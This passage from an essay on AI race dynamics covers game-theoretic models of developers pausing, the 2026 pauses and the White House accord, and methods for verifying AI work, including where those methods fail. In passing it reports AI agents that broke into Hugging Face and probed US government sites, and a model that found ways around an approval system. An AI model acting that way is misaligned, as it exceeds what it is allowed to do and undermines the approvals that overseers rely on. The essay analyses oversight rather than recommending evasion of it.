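The ceiling is a long way from safety. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster along the way:

| Stopping point | Technology level | Chance of disaster by then |
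|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms if they could bind themselves to stop together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

Firms that advance together take no market share from each other, so their joint gain is only 0.3, and both would be better off stopping early. But if either stopped alone, the other could carry on and take its customers. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute for numbers like these, both firms race to the ceiling. Perfect transparency about conduct therefore limits the race, but the limit can be at a very dangerous level.

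### When news of a stop is slow

Real developers can't see each other stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, news that a rival has stopped arrives at a rate ω, so the average detection lag is 1/ω. The news is conclusive, but it doesn't show when the rival stopped. Until it arrives, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or stopped some time ago.

The lag hurts the firm that stops first. Its technology stands still while its rival wins over its customers, and the risk of disaster continues because the rival is still racing. In a simpler example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard is constant at 1, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. Since the hazard is greater than the 0.5 growth rate, the ceiling is zero, and two firms that could see each other would stop at once.

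The firm's prospects, as multiples of its current profit per unit of time, are:

- 1 / 0.1 = 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18 if both race forever,
- 1 / (0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

A firm that stops first, against a rival that will stop on hearing of it, gets something between 0.74 and 10:

0.74 + 9.26 × ω / (ω + 1.35).

This is more than 1.18 only if ω is above 1/15, which means an average lag of less than 15 units of time. If news is slower than that, endless racing is self-sustaining. Each firm expects the other to race until it hears of a stop, so it does better by racing too, which confirms the other's expectation and makes disaster certain. Fudenberg and Koh stress that this is the worst equilibrium and that others, in which both firms stop, still exist.

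A lag of 15 is an extremely lenient limit. With a hazard of 1, a race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, so the rival has only one chance in 16 of hearing before then. That chance is enough because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. A firm needs faster news if the danger is smaller, if it is impatient or if progress is more profitable. With a hazard of 0.6, for example, the longest tolerable lag falls to 7.

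### The advantage of stopping second

Once the news is fast enough to rule out endless racing, a different problem appears. A firm that keeps going while its rival stands still wins customers until it learns of the stop, so each would like the other to stop first. In the same example, the two roles compare as follows:

| Average lag | Stopping first | Racing beside a stopped rival until the news arrives |
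|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

The second firm to stop always does better. The result is a war of attrition, in which both firms would rather stop than race forever, but each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

Faster news shortens the wait because it shrinks the reward for holding out. Going second is worth 2.2 more than going first at a lag of 1, but only 0.6 more at a lag of 0.1. Meanwhile, both firms lose value at an initial rate of 7.5 per further unit of joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the news is fast enough, the race's expected overshoot past its ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. Halving an already short lag would about halve their upper limit on this overshoot.

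### How much trust is enough

So far, each firm has known that the other would stop if it had good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", but a sane company that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way. In this model, trust is the probability p that the rival is rational, and the formulas use the odds ℓ = p / (1 − p). A 50% chance gives ℓ = 1, and a 20% chance gives ℓ = 0.25.

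There are two ways for rational firms to stop. They can stop together on a date they both expect, which works only if neither prefers to race on until it has heard that the other really stopped. Or one can go first and hope that the other follows, which has to be better than racing forever. Either way, a firm that stops beside a rival that never will loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44. To find how much trust each way requires, divide this loss by what the firm gains if the rival is rational:

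- odds needed to stop together = 0.44 / (10 − value of waiting for news),
- odds needed to stop first = 0.44 / (value of stopping first − 1.18).

With an average lag of 2, the table above gives 5.45 for waiting and 3.24 for stopping first. The necessary odds are then about 0.10 and 0.21, which divide trust into three zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | No firm ever stops, in any equilibrium |
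| 9% to 17% | Stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever |

In the middle zone, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, so agreeing on a date could make the difference between stopping and ruin. In the high zone, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most

(odds needed to stop first / ℓ)².

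When the average lag is 0.5, the odds needed to stop first are 0.086. If each firm thinks the other is 20% likely to be rational (odds of 0.25), the limit is (0.086 / 0.25)², or about 12%. If each puts that chance at 50%, the limit falls to 0.7%.

These figures apply only when both firms are rational, which makes them less reassuring. If each has a 50% chance of being rational, there is a 75% chance that at least one never stops, and one is enough for disaster. Faster news that a rival has stopped would help only if the other firm is willing to follow.

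### How faster news can undo a joint stop

Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, but it also makes it cheaper to wait and see. At some levels of trust, the second effect sets in before the first is large enough to help. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with ℓ = 0.09, which means that each firm thinks the other has about an 8% chance of being rational. Weighting each payoff by that chance gives:

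| Choice | Lag 3.3 (ω = 0.3) | Lag 1 (ω = 1) | Lag 0.5 (ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for news that the rival has stopped | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The first two rows assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date. The last two assume that it races until it learns that another firm has stopped. With a lag of 3.3, waiting is slightly worse than stopping on time, so the firms can keep to their date. With a lag of 1, each firm would rather wait for confirmation, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still worse than racing at that lag, so no firm stops first, and disaster is certain. Stopping first is better than racing only when the lag is 0.5.

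The turning points are ω = 0.43, where the joint stop breaks down, and ω = 1.79, where stopping first becomes worthwhile. Passing the second point brings little security at first, since at ω = 2 the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, faster news destroys a joint stop without replacing it only if trust is between about 7% and 12%. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas give a range of 34% to 42%. The effect therefore doesn't require extreme distrust, but it occurs only within a narrow range of trust. Within that range, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm where a large one would help.

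In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sums up the paper's lesson as "trust, but verify" and compares it with nuclear arms control. The slogan fits for most values of the chance that the rival is rational. But in the original example, if that chance is below about 5%, a firm would not stop first even if it could instantly see whether its rival had slowed down.

### Restarting, lasting danger and more rivals

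Companies that pause can start again, but the model assumes they can't. Fudenberg and Koh dropped this assumption in their follow-up paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm can change its speed at any time. In the new model, safety research steadily raises the level of technology that is safe to build, and a disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above that level. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

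Whether firms pace or race depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the safe level. In an example where safety advances at half the firms' top speed, pacing can't last if the effective hazard is below 0.5, and above 1, racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may end up doing either. With an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down for a rival that never does, and 0.3448 if it races. That 1.5% loss is enough to keep both firms racing even though both would prefer to pace.

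The follow-up also confirms that prompt news helps sustain pacing. If rivals can see a firm's work only after a fixed lag, a firm that breaks the agreement builds a lead in secret and keeps it after they find out. With the same speeds and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safe level, pacing can survive a lag of up to 0.61 units of time under the formulas. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. If the hazard is above 1, pacing can survive any lag.

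One reliable report is enough to show that a rival has stopped permanently, but if the rival can restart, the report goes out of date and others have to keep watching for as long as the pause is supposed to last. The ability to restart can also help, because the threat of resuming the race gives each side a reason to keep its word. Fudenberg and Koh expect such threats to make stops below the old ceiling possible, although the same threats could also sustain races beyond it.

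The assumption that danger ends when development does is harder to give up. Suppose that the most advanced AI already built remains dangerous after everyone has stopped. Stopping then saves a firm only from the further growth of the hazard. In the market-share example, the rule becomes

0.8 ≤ 0.4 × hazard / (0.1 + hazard).

The right side can never reach 0.4, so the firms never stop, however clearly they see each other. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, because a firm that already lives with a severe risk has less future profit to protect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful result because, in its model, existing AI becomes safer during a pause as safety research catches up. Whether a pause is worth joining may therefore depend on whether developers use the time for safety research.

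Both papers also assume that the firms agree on the hazard. In the simpler example, a firm that thought the hazard was 0.4 would keep racing whatever its rival did, because it gains at a rate of 0.5. Learning about its rival's conduct sooner would not change that decision.

More rivals make a single company's restraint less effective. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several laboratories that decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It covers the period from when AI automates software engineering for machine learning to when it surpasses the best human scientists. Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace that was jointly best for all three, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions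 taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the contrast matters more than the figures.

Each laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, while under a shared rule, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. The gap is so wide because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds and hopes to win the race.

Gan then lets one laboratory commit to a slower pace. With N laboratories, a small cut by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for market leadership is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what every surviving laboratory keeps whether or not it leads. Otherwise, the others speed up. The condition always holds with two laboratories. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times what survivors keep, and with four, more than eight times. In the three-laboratory case that Gan calibrates,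 a large cut does make the others slow down, but only part of the way.

These laboratories know about the restraint from the start, so delayed information does not explain their weak response. The optimistic result, in which each firm follows the one that stopped before it, however many firms there are, holds only at a ceiling where every remaining firm has already lost its reason to race. Gan also points out that the White House accord sets no limit on speed. An auditor could approve a company's safety controls while the company was developing AI as fast as it could.

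### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change made Anthropic's intentions clearer but gave rivals less reason to expect restraint in a close race, which is the kind Amodei says American developers are in. The 1,386 AI company employees who signed the July petition "Pacing the Frontier" urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Hassabis and Amodei had said they would prefer to slow down.

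OpenAI made the first big pause of the summer, for security reasons. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, explained that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and that its upcoming model, Astra, showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold and that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

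On 25 September OpenAI halted the training of its latest models, hours after it disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Anthropic, for its part, announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its delay of November makes four pauses in about five months:

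| Pause | What stopped | When rivals could learn of it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | 18 August, after it had ended | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its latest models | 25 September | Until 1 October |
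| Anthropic, November | First training stage of its next model | 30 November | At least six weeks |

No rival appears to have responded to any of these pauses by pausing too. Anthropic's summer pause became public less than two weeks after OpenAI's, but Anthropic presented it as work on its own alignment and security. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that at least one competitor was speeding up in August. That is weak evidence, and a company could have slowed down in response without saying so. Rivals were quick to endorse a slower pace in September, but doing so didn't require them to give anything up.

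Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests some reasons for the silence. A rival could not have joined OpenAI's two-week pause, because the news came after it was over. OpenAI also made both of its pauses for repairs, and was going to resume when it was satisfied with its own safeguards, whether or not others stopped too. And "pause" can mean very different things. OpenAI also describes pausing the internal use of a model designed for long tasks, after the model found ways around an approval system. Rivals who hear only that a company has paused may not know whether it has stopped making progress or is only using one model less.

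Still, the pauses may have given rivals some evidence about whether they can trust OpenAI. A company that never stops for anything would not have accepted the delays, and OpenAI said that it expects to "hit pause" again. This makes it less likely that OpenAI is the "crazy" type, but a company that stops to fix its own security may refuse to stop for a competitor's sake. Foreign rivals also have to consider the US government. Condon reported that Trump said in the same week that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

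OpenAI's autumn pause showed how easily rivals can miss a restart. The company resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after announcing the halt, but did not disclose this until a later Friday that month, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. A competitor that had paused in response would have stayed paused without knowing that OpenAI was training again. Anthropic gave rivals more information about its November delay by announcing a minimum length while they still had time to match it.

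## Checking claims without giving away secrets

Rivals have good reason to doubt a company that announces a pause, because a developer benefits when its rivals slow down, whether or not it does so itself. In the stag hunt from the opening section, a rival's restraint raises a developer's payoff from 0 to 4 if the developer also slows down, and from 2 to 3 if it races. A company that means to race therefore also has reason to promise restraint, and rivals can't tell from the promise alone whether the company will keep it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument about games of this type in 1990.

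Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Cheap talk works well when nobody gains by lying, as when two people on the phone agree where to meet. It can also help firms that already partly trust each other agree on a date to stop together, but it does little to create that trust.

### Promises and costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) how a party can prove its good faith to someone who doubts it. In his model, a trustworthy player wants to cooperate if the other does, as in a stag hunt, while an untrustworthy player would rather exploit a partner who cooperates, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither player knows which kind the other is.

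Kydd's answer is the costly signal, an act that a party with bad intentions would give up too much by imitating. In his model, players interact twice, with less at stake the first time. An untrustworthy player that cooperates in the first round so it can cheat in the second gives up what it could have gained by cheating immediately. If too little is at stake in the first round, everyone cooperates and nobody learns whom to trust, but if too much is at stake, even a trustworthy player is afraid to go first.

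A good signal is one that an honest company gains by sending and a cheating company does not, so expense alone is not enough. Suppose that B wants to persuade A to slow down. In the two tables of the opening section, success raises an honest B's payoff from 2 to 4, because both then slow, and a cheating B's payoff from 2 to 5, because B then races alone. A large donation to safety research costs both kinds of company the same, so a cheating B would make any donation that an honest B would make. A halt in training does more harm to a company that is trying to get ahead. If it lowers an honest B's payoff by 1 and a cheating B's by 4, only the honest B gains by halting.

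How far A should change its mind depends on how often each kind of company would send the signal. By Bayes' rule,

new estimate = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × c),

where p is A's earlier estimate that B is honest, h is the chance that an honest company sends the signal and c is the chance that a cheat does. With an earlier estimate of 40% and some invented chances, the results are:

| What A observes | Honest company does this | Cheat does this | A's new estimate that B is honest |
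|---|---|---|---|
| A promise to slow down | 100% | 95% | 41% |
| A long halt in training | 80% | 10% | 84% |
| No halt | 20% | 90% | 13% |

A few cheaters halt anyway, perhaps because their new chips are late and they lose little by halting. The promise leaves A's confidence well below the two thirds it needs to slow down in the stag hunt, and the halt raises it above that level.

The halt is persuasive only if A can confirm it. If half of all cheats could fake a halt, A's estimate would rise to just 52%, and A would keep racing. No outsider can confirm Anthropic's delay of November 2026, so it has this weakness.

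Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who told the United Nations in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and remove 10,000 tanks from Europe. He asked for nothing in return, and Western governments could watch the tanks leave. Kydd argues that steps like this convinced Western leaders of Soviet good faith.

### Why states refuse inspection

Letting inspectors in can itself signal that a party intends to comply, because a party that plans to cheat has more to fear from them. But honest parties also have secrets to protect. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute most failures of arms control to a tradeoff between transparency and security. If catching a cheat takes more openness than one side can safely allow, the two sides won't sign an agreement, even though both would save money by arming less.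 Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

In Iraq, nobody found a way to check for forbidden weapons without exposing other secrets. UN inspectors spent most of the 1990s looking for the weapons, but the organisations that hid the evidence also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who followed the documents learned how he protected himself. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, including sites belonging to those organisations. A few weeks later American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq kept inspectors out until 2002. The United States invaded the following year, largely over weapons that its search teams then failed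 to find.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces from 2011 to February 2026, let each side count the warheads on the other's missiles without learning how they worked. Inspectors picked a missile at short notice, and their hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under covers. These visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and Russia later refused to resume them, so a good inspection method doesn't guarantee that a government will keep allowing inspections.

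The covers worked because the treaty limited the number of warheads on each missile, which inspectors could count without seeing the design. Some claims about AI may be checkable in a similar way. An inspector might confirm that a data centre is idle without learning how its owner trains models. It is much harder to protect a company's secrets while checking whether it follows its own safety rules, because an inspector has to read internal records and talk to staff.

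### What outsiders can observe

| Method | Who looks | What they can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | A firm or nonprofit that the developer invites | Documents, test results and chosen models, at agreed times | Work between visits and anything the developer leaves out |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | Training, internal tools, incidents and staff discussions, as far as the agreement allows | Projects that the company keeps from them |
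| Whistleblowing | Employees | Whatever their jobs let them see | Projects they don't work on |
| Monitoring of chips and data centres | Governments, chip makers and independent researchers | Buildings, power supply, and the number and location of chips | What the chips are computing |
| Yes-or-no inspection | A machine that both sides trust | Detailed records of a training run | Everything except the answer |

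Outside audits already work across competing companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. All four were willing to show METR things they would not show each other. But the assessment covered one month and examined how much risk the companies' internal AI agents posed, so a rival could not use it to tell whether any of the four had slowed down.

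An auditor also depends on what the audited company provides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to make this dependence visible. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditor. A rival deciding whether to give up its lead would want something close to the highest level.

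Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its auditors. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids frontier developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but it protects only those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. An engineer who discovers that a paused training run has secretly restarted may not qualify. Fear of dismissal can also keep people quiet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. He warns that the firings may discourage others, whether or not they were justified.

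Satellites can already find large data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates their electrical power from images of their cooling equipment and from public permits. These estimates are good evidence of what a developer could train, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Counting chips as they leave the factory also has gaps, because smuggling can hide where they end up. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

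Devices inside the data centre could reveal more. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data, and a monitor on the connecting cables could detect this traffic without reading it. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it involves running the model on tasks, which looks like ordinary use. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's pause in the summer was a pause in reinforcement learning.

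In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking large-scale AI work, based on security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually combine these methods to verify an agreement, so that verification would still work if one method failed. But they warn that much of the equipment doesn't exist yet or still needs testing against a determined cheat.

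An inspection that returns only a yes or no would come closest to the covered warheads. Yonadav Shavit set out one version in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A developer records the steps of a training run and hands over a digital fingerprint of the record, which would no longer match if the developer changed the record later. A sealed computer then repeats some randomly chosen steps and reports only whether the results agree. If 1% of the steps are false, a check of 300 steps misses all of them with probability

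0.99^300 ≈ 5%.

The inspector learns nothing else about the run. But this method can only test a run that the developer has declared, and both sides have to trust the sealed computer. In October 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors with cheap equipment. The attacker could then forge the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its protected mode. A state that owns the data centre would have that access.

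Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware, but generating them is still too slow. A 2024 system called zkLLM can prove that a model produced a given output without revealing the model, but it needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Frontier models are far larger, and training one takes vastly more computation than running it once.

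### The commitments of September 2026

Embedded evaluators need no new technology, which partly explains why they became the favoured method so quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed them as the first of three steps for every frontier developer and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He called this the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development, and cited the supervisors who work inside some banks. He argued that permanent evaluators would also make it easier for companies to agree on standards while they wait for laws (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

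OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea at once. He said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

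- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use,
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work,
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again,
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. It also leaves each company a lot of freedom. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither provides for a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a step away from a June order in which the president set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. Trump now favoured what he called "self-policing".

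In December the signatories met officials and agreed on dates. They are to hire an auditor and form their internal teams by the end of the year, and to announce how they will introduce their controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

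### What the companies have put into practice

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they have other significant business with.

In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk teams, and it encourages its staff to share information with them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside assessor. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier learn more and can publish without approval. METR is so far the only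 assessor in the top tier.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ a good deal from Anthropic's agreement with METR:

| Arrangement | Scope and access | What the assessor may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with near-employee access | Its own assessments; Anthropic can't block them but may ask for narrow removals, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
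| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developer | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's tests for unwanted behaviour | Findings, but none about models used only inside the company |
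| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may disclose the refusal. METR can explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. With these rights in place, a rival can at least see where the gaps are. Evaluators had less freedom in an earlier pilot at OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently reveal what OpenAI had removed.

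Assessors at OpenAI have much less access than Altman pledged. They can't read the company's internal chat, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

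The assessments' narrow scope matters more for race pressure than the missing chat messages. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI announced another pause, these agreements would give its rivals no independent confirmation. METR's place inside Anthropic is more promising, because an evaluator with near-employee access and the right to publish could probably tell whether a promised delay was real. Anthropic would have to make checking such promises part of METR's job, and rivals would have to trust METR.

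### Spies, captured auditors and hidden projects

CNA reports that companies worry evaluators working inside them could carry secrets to competitors. The concern is reasonable, since METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and would be an attractive target for thieves. METR's updates list two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

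Companies can limit this risk without shutting evaluators out. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had staff accompany the evaluators, who worked on devices that never left the building. A few evaluators also add little to the number of people who already know a company's secrets, many of whom will later work for a competitor. These precautions are less reassuring between states, because Washington could not sue a Chinese inspector who leaked secrets the way an American company can sue an evaluator.

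The most common complaint about the new arrangements is that the auditors may lose their independence from the companies they check. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams, chooses which staff they meet and can withhold material to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the magazine criticises are in the published agreements. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells this kind of assurance, also raises doubts in *Schellman CEO*, asking who audits the AI auditors.

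An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that who chooses and pays auditors matters a great deal. Factories there normally picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) instead assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The researchers made these changes together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Still, the accord leaves AI companies in much the same position as the factories under the old system.

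METR is a partial exception. It relies on donations rather than fees from the companies it evaluates, and has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It has also publicly criticised companies it evaluates, which an auditor under their control would be unlikely to do. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that was not public, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. METR also still depends on companies for access. When it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text (METR, 2026).

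Even honest evaluators may be too few for the work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR's six people have to keep up with everything an AI company writes and also design their own tests. A small team could check a narrow claim, such as whether a particular training run has begun, far more easily than it could vouch for the safety of the whole company.

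Evaluators also can't inspect a project they don't know about, or a company that never invites them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Of the three, only xAI has signed the White House accord. A government could build a secret laboratory while showing inspectors a public one.

Defenders of verification reply that a frontier project is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of power, many scarce chips and a large staff. Suppose that satellites, chip records and employees each have a 50% chance of exposing a secret project within a year. If they fail independently, the project escapes all three one time in eight. For an observer who began with a 40% estimate that the rival was honest, a year without any discovery would raise it to

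0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125) ≈ 84%,

as much as the costly halt did in the earlier example. But the three checks may fail together, because a government that can bury a data centre can also buy chips in secret and frighten its engineers. If all three combined catch only half of the cheats, the estimate rises to 57%, which is too low for the observer to slow down in that stag hunt. A year is also a long time to wait for news when the leading developers are only months apart.

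## Sharing research, models and methods

Developers who share research, models or methods hand over know-how, whereas an inspector tries to establish what a rival is doing without learning how it does it. A company that reads a competitor's test scores may learn that it is behind, but if it gets the competitor's training code, it can start to catch up.

Sharing know-how reduces the benefit of being first, because a winner whose methods are widely known can't keep all the gains. But it also narrows the gap between rivals, which can tempt both to neglect safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where the more capable team always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8 give a safety level of 0.5. If sharing halves only the gap, safety falls to 0.25. If it halves only enmity, because the loser would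 still get much of the benefit, safety rises to 1. If it halves both, safety stays at 0.5. In this model, sharing makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap.

### Openness about what?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, treated openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices for a developer. He thought that openness about safety and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run, but that openness about science, code and possibly capabilities could make the final stage of the race more dangerous.

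In the short run, publishing code and algorithms lets more people use them at almost no extra cost. Over a few years, the effect on progress depends on whether companies choose to publish or a rule forces them all to. A rule might discourage investment by making it harder for firms to profit from their own ideas. But firms also have selfish reasons to publish, since good researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them present their work. A firm can also give away software and sell related services. Bostrom concluded that companies that chose to publish more of their basic research would probably speed up AI a little and do more good than harm at first.

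His long-run worries are about control, meaning whether a very advanced AI does what its designers intend. Faster progress leaves less time to solve this problem. Openness may not speed up safety research by as much as other AI research, because safety researchers already publish most of their work. Still, Bostrom expected only a modest effect on speed and was more concerned about what happens when everyone has the same algorithms. Only computing power and data would then separate the competitors, and the leader would lose two options:

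- **Pausing.** If a control method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished, a leader with a shorter lead can't use it without being overtaken.
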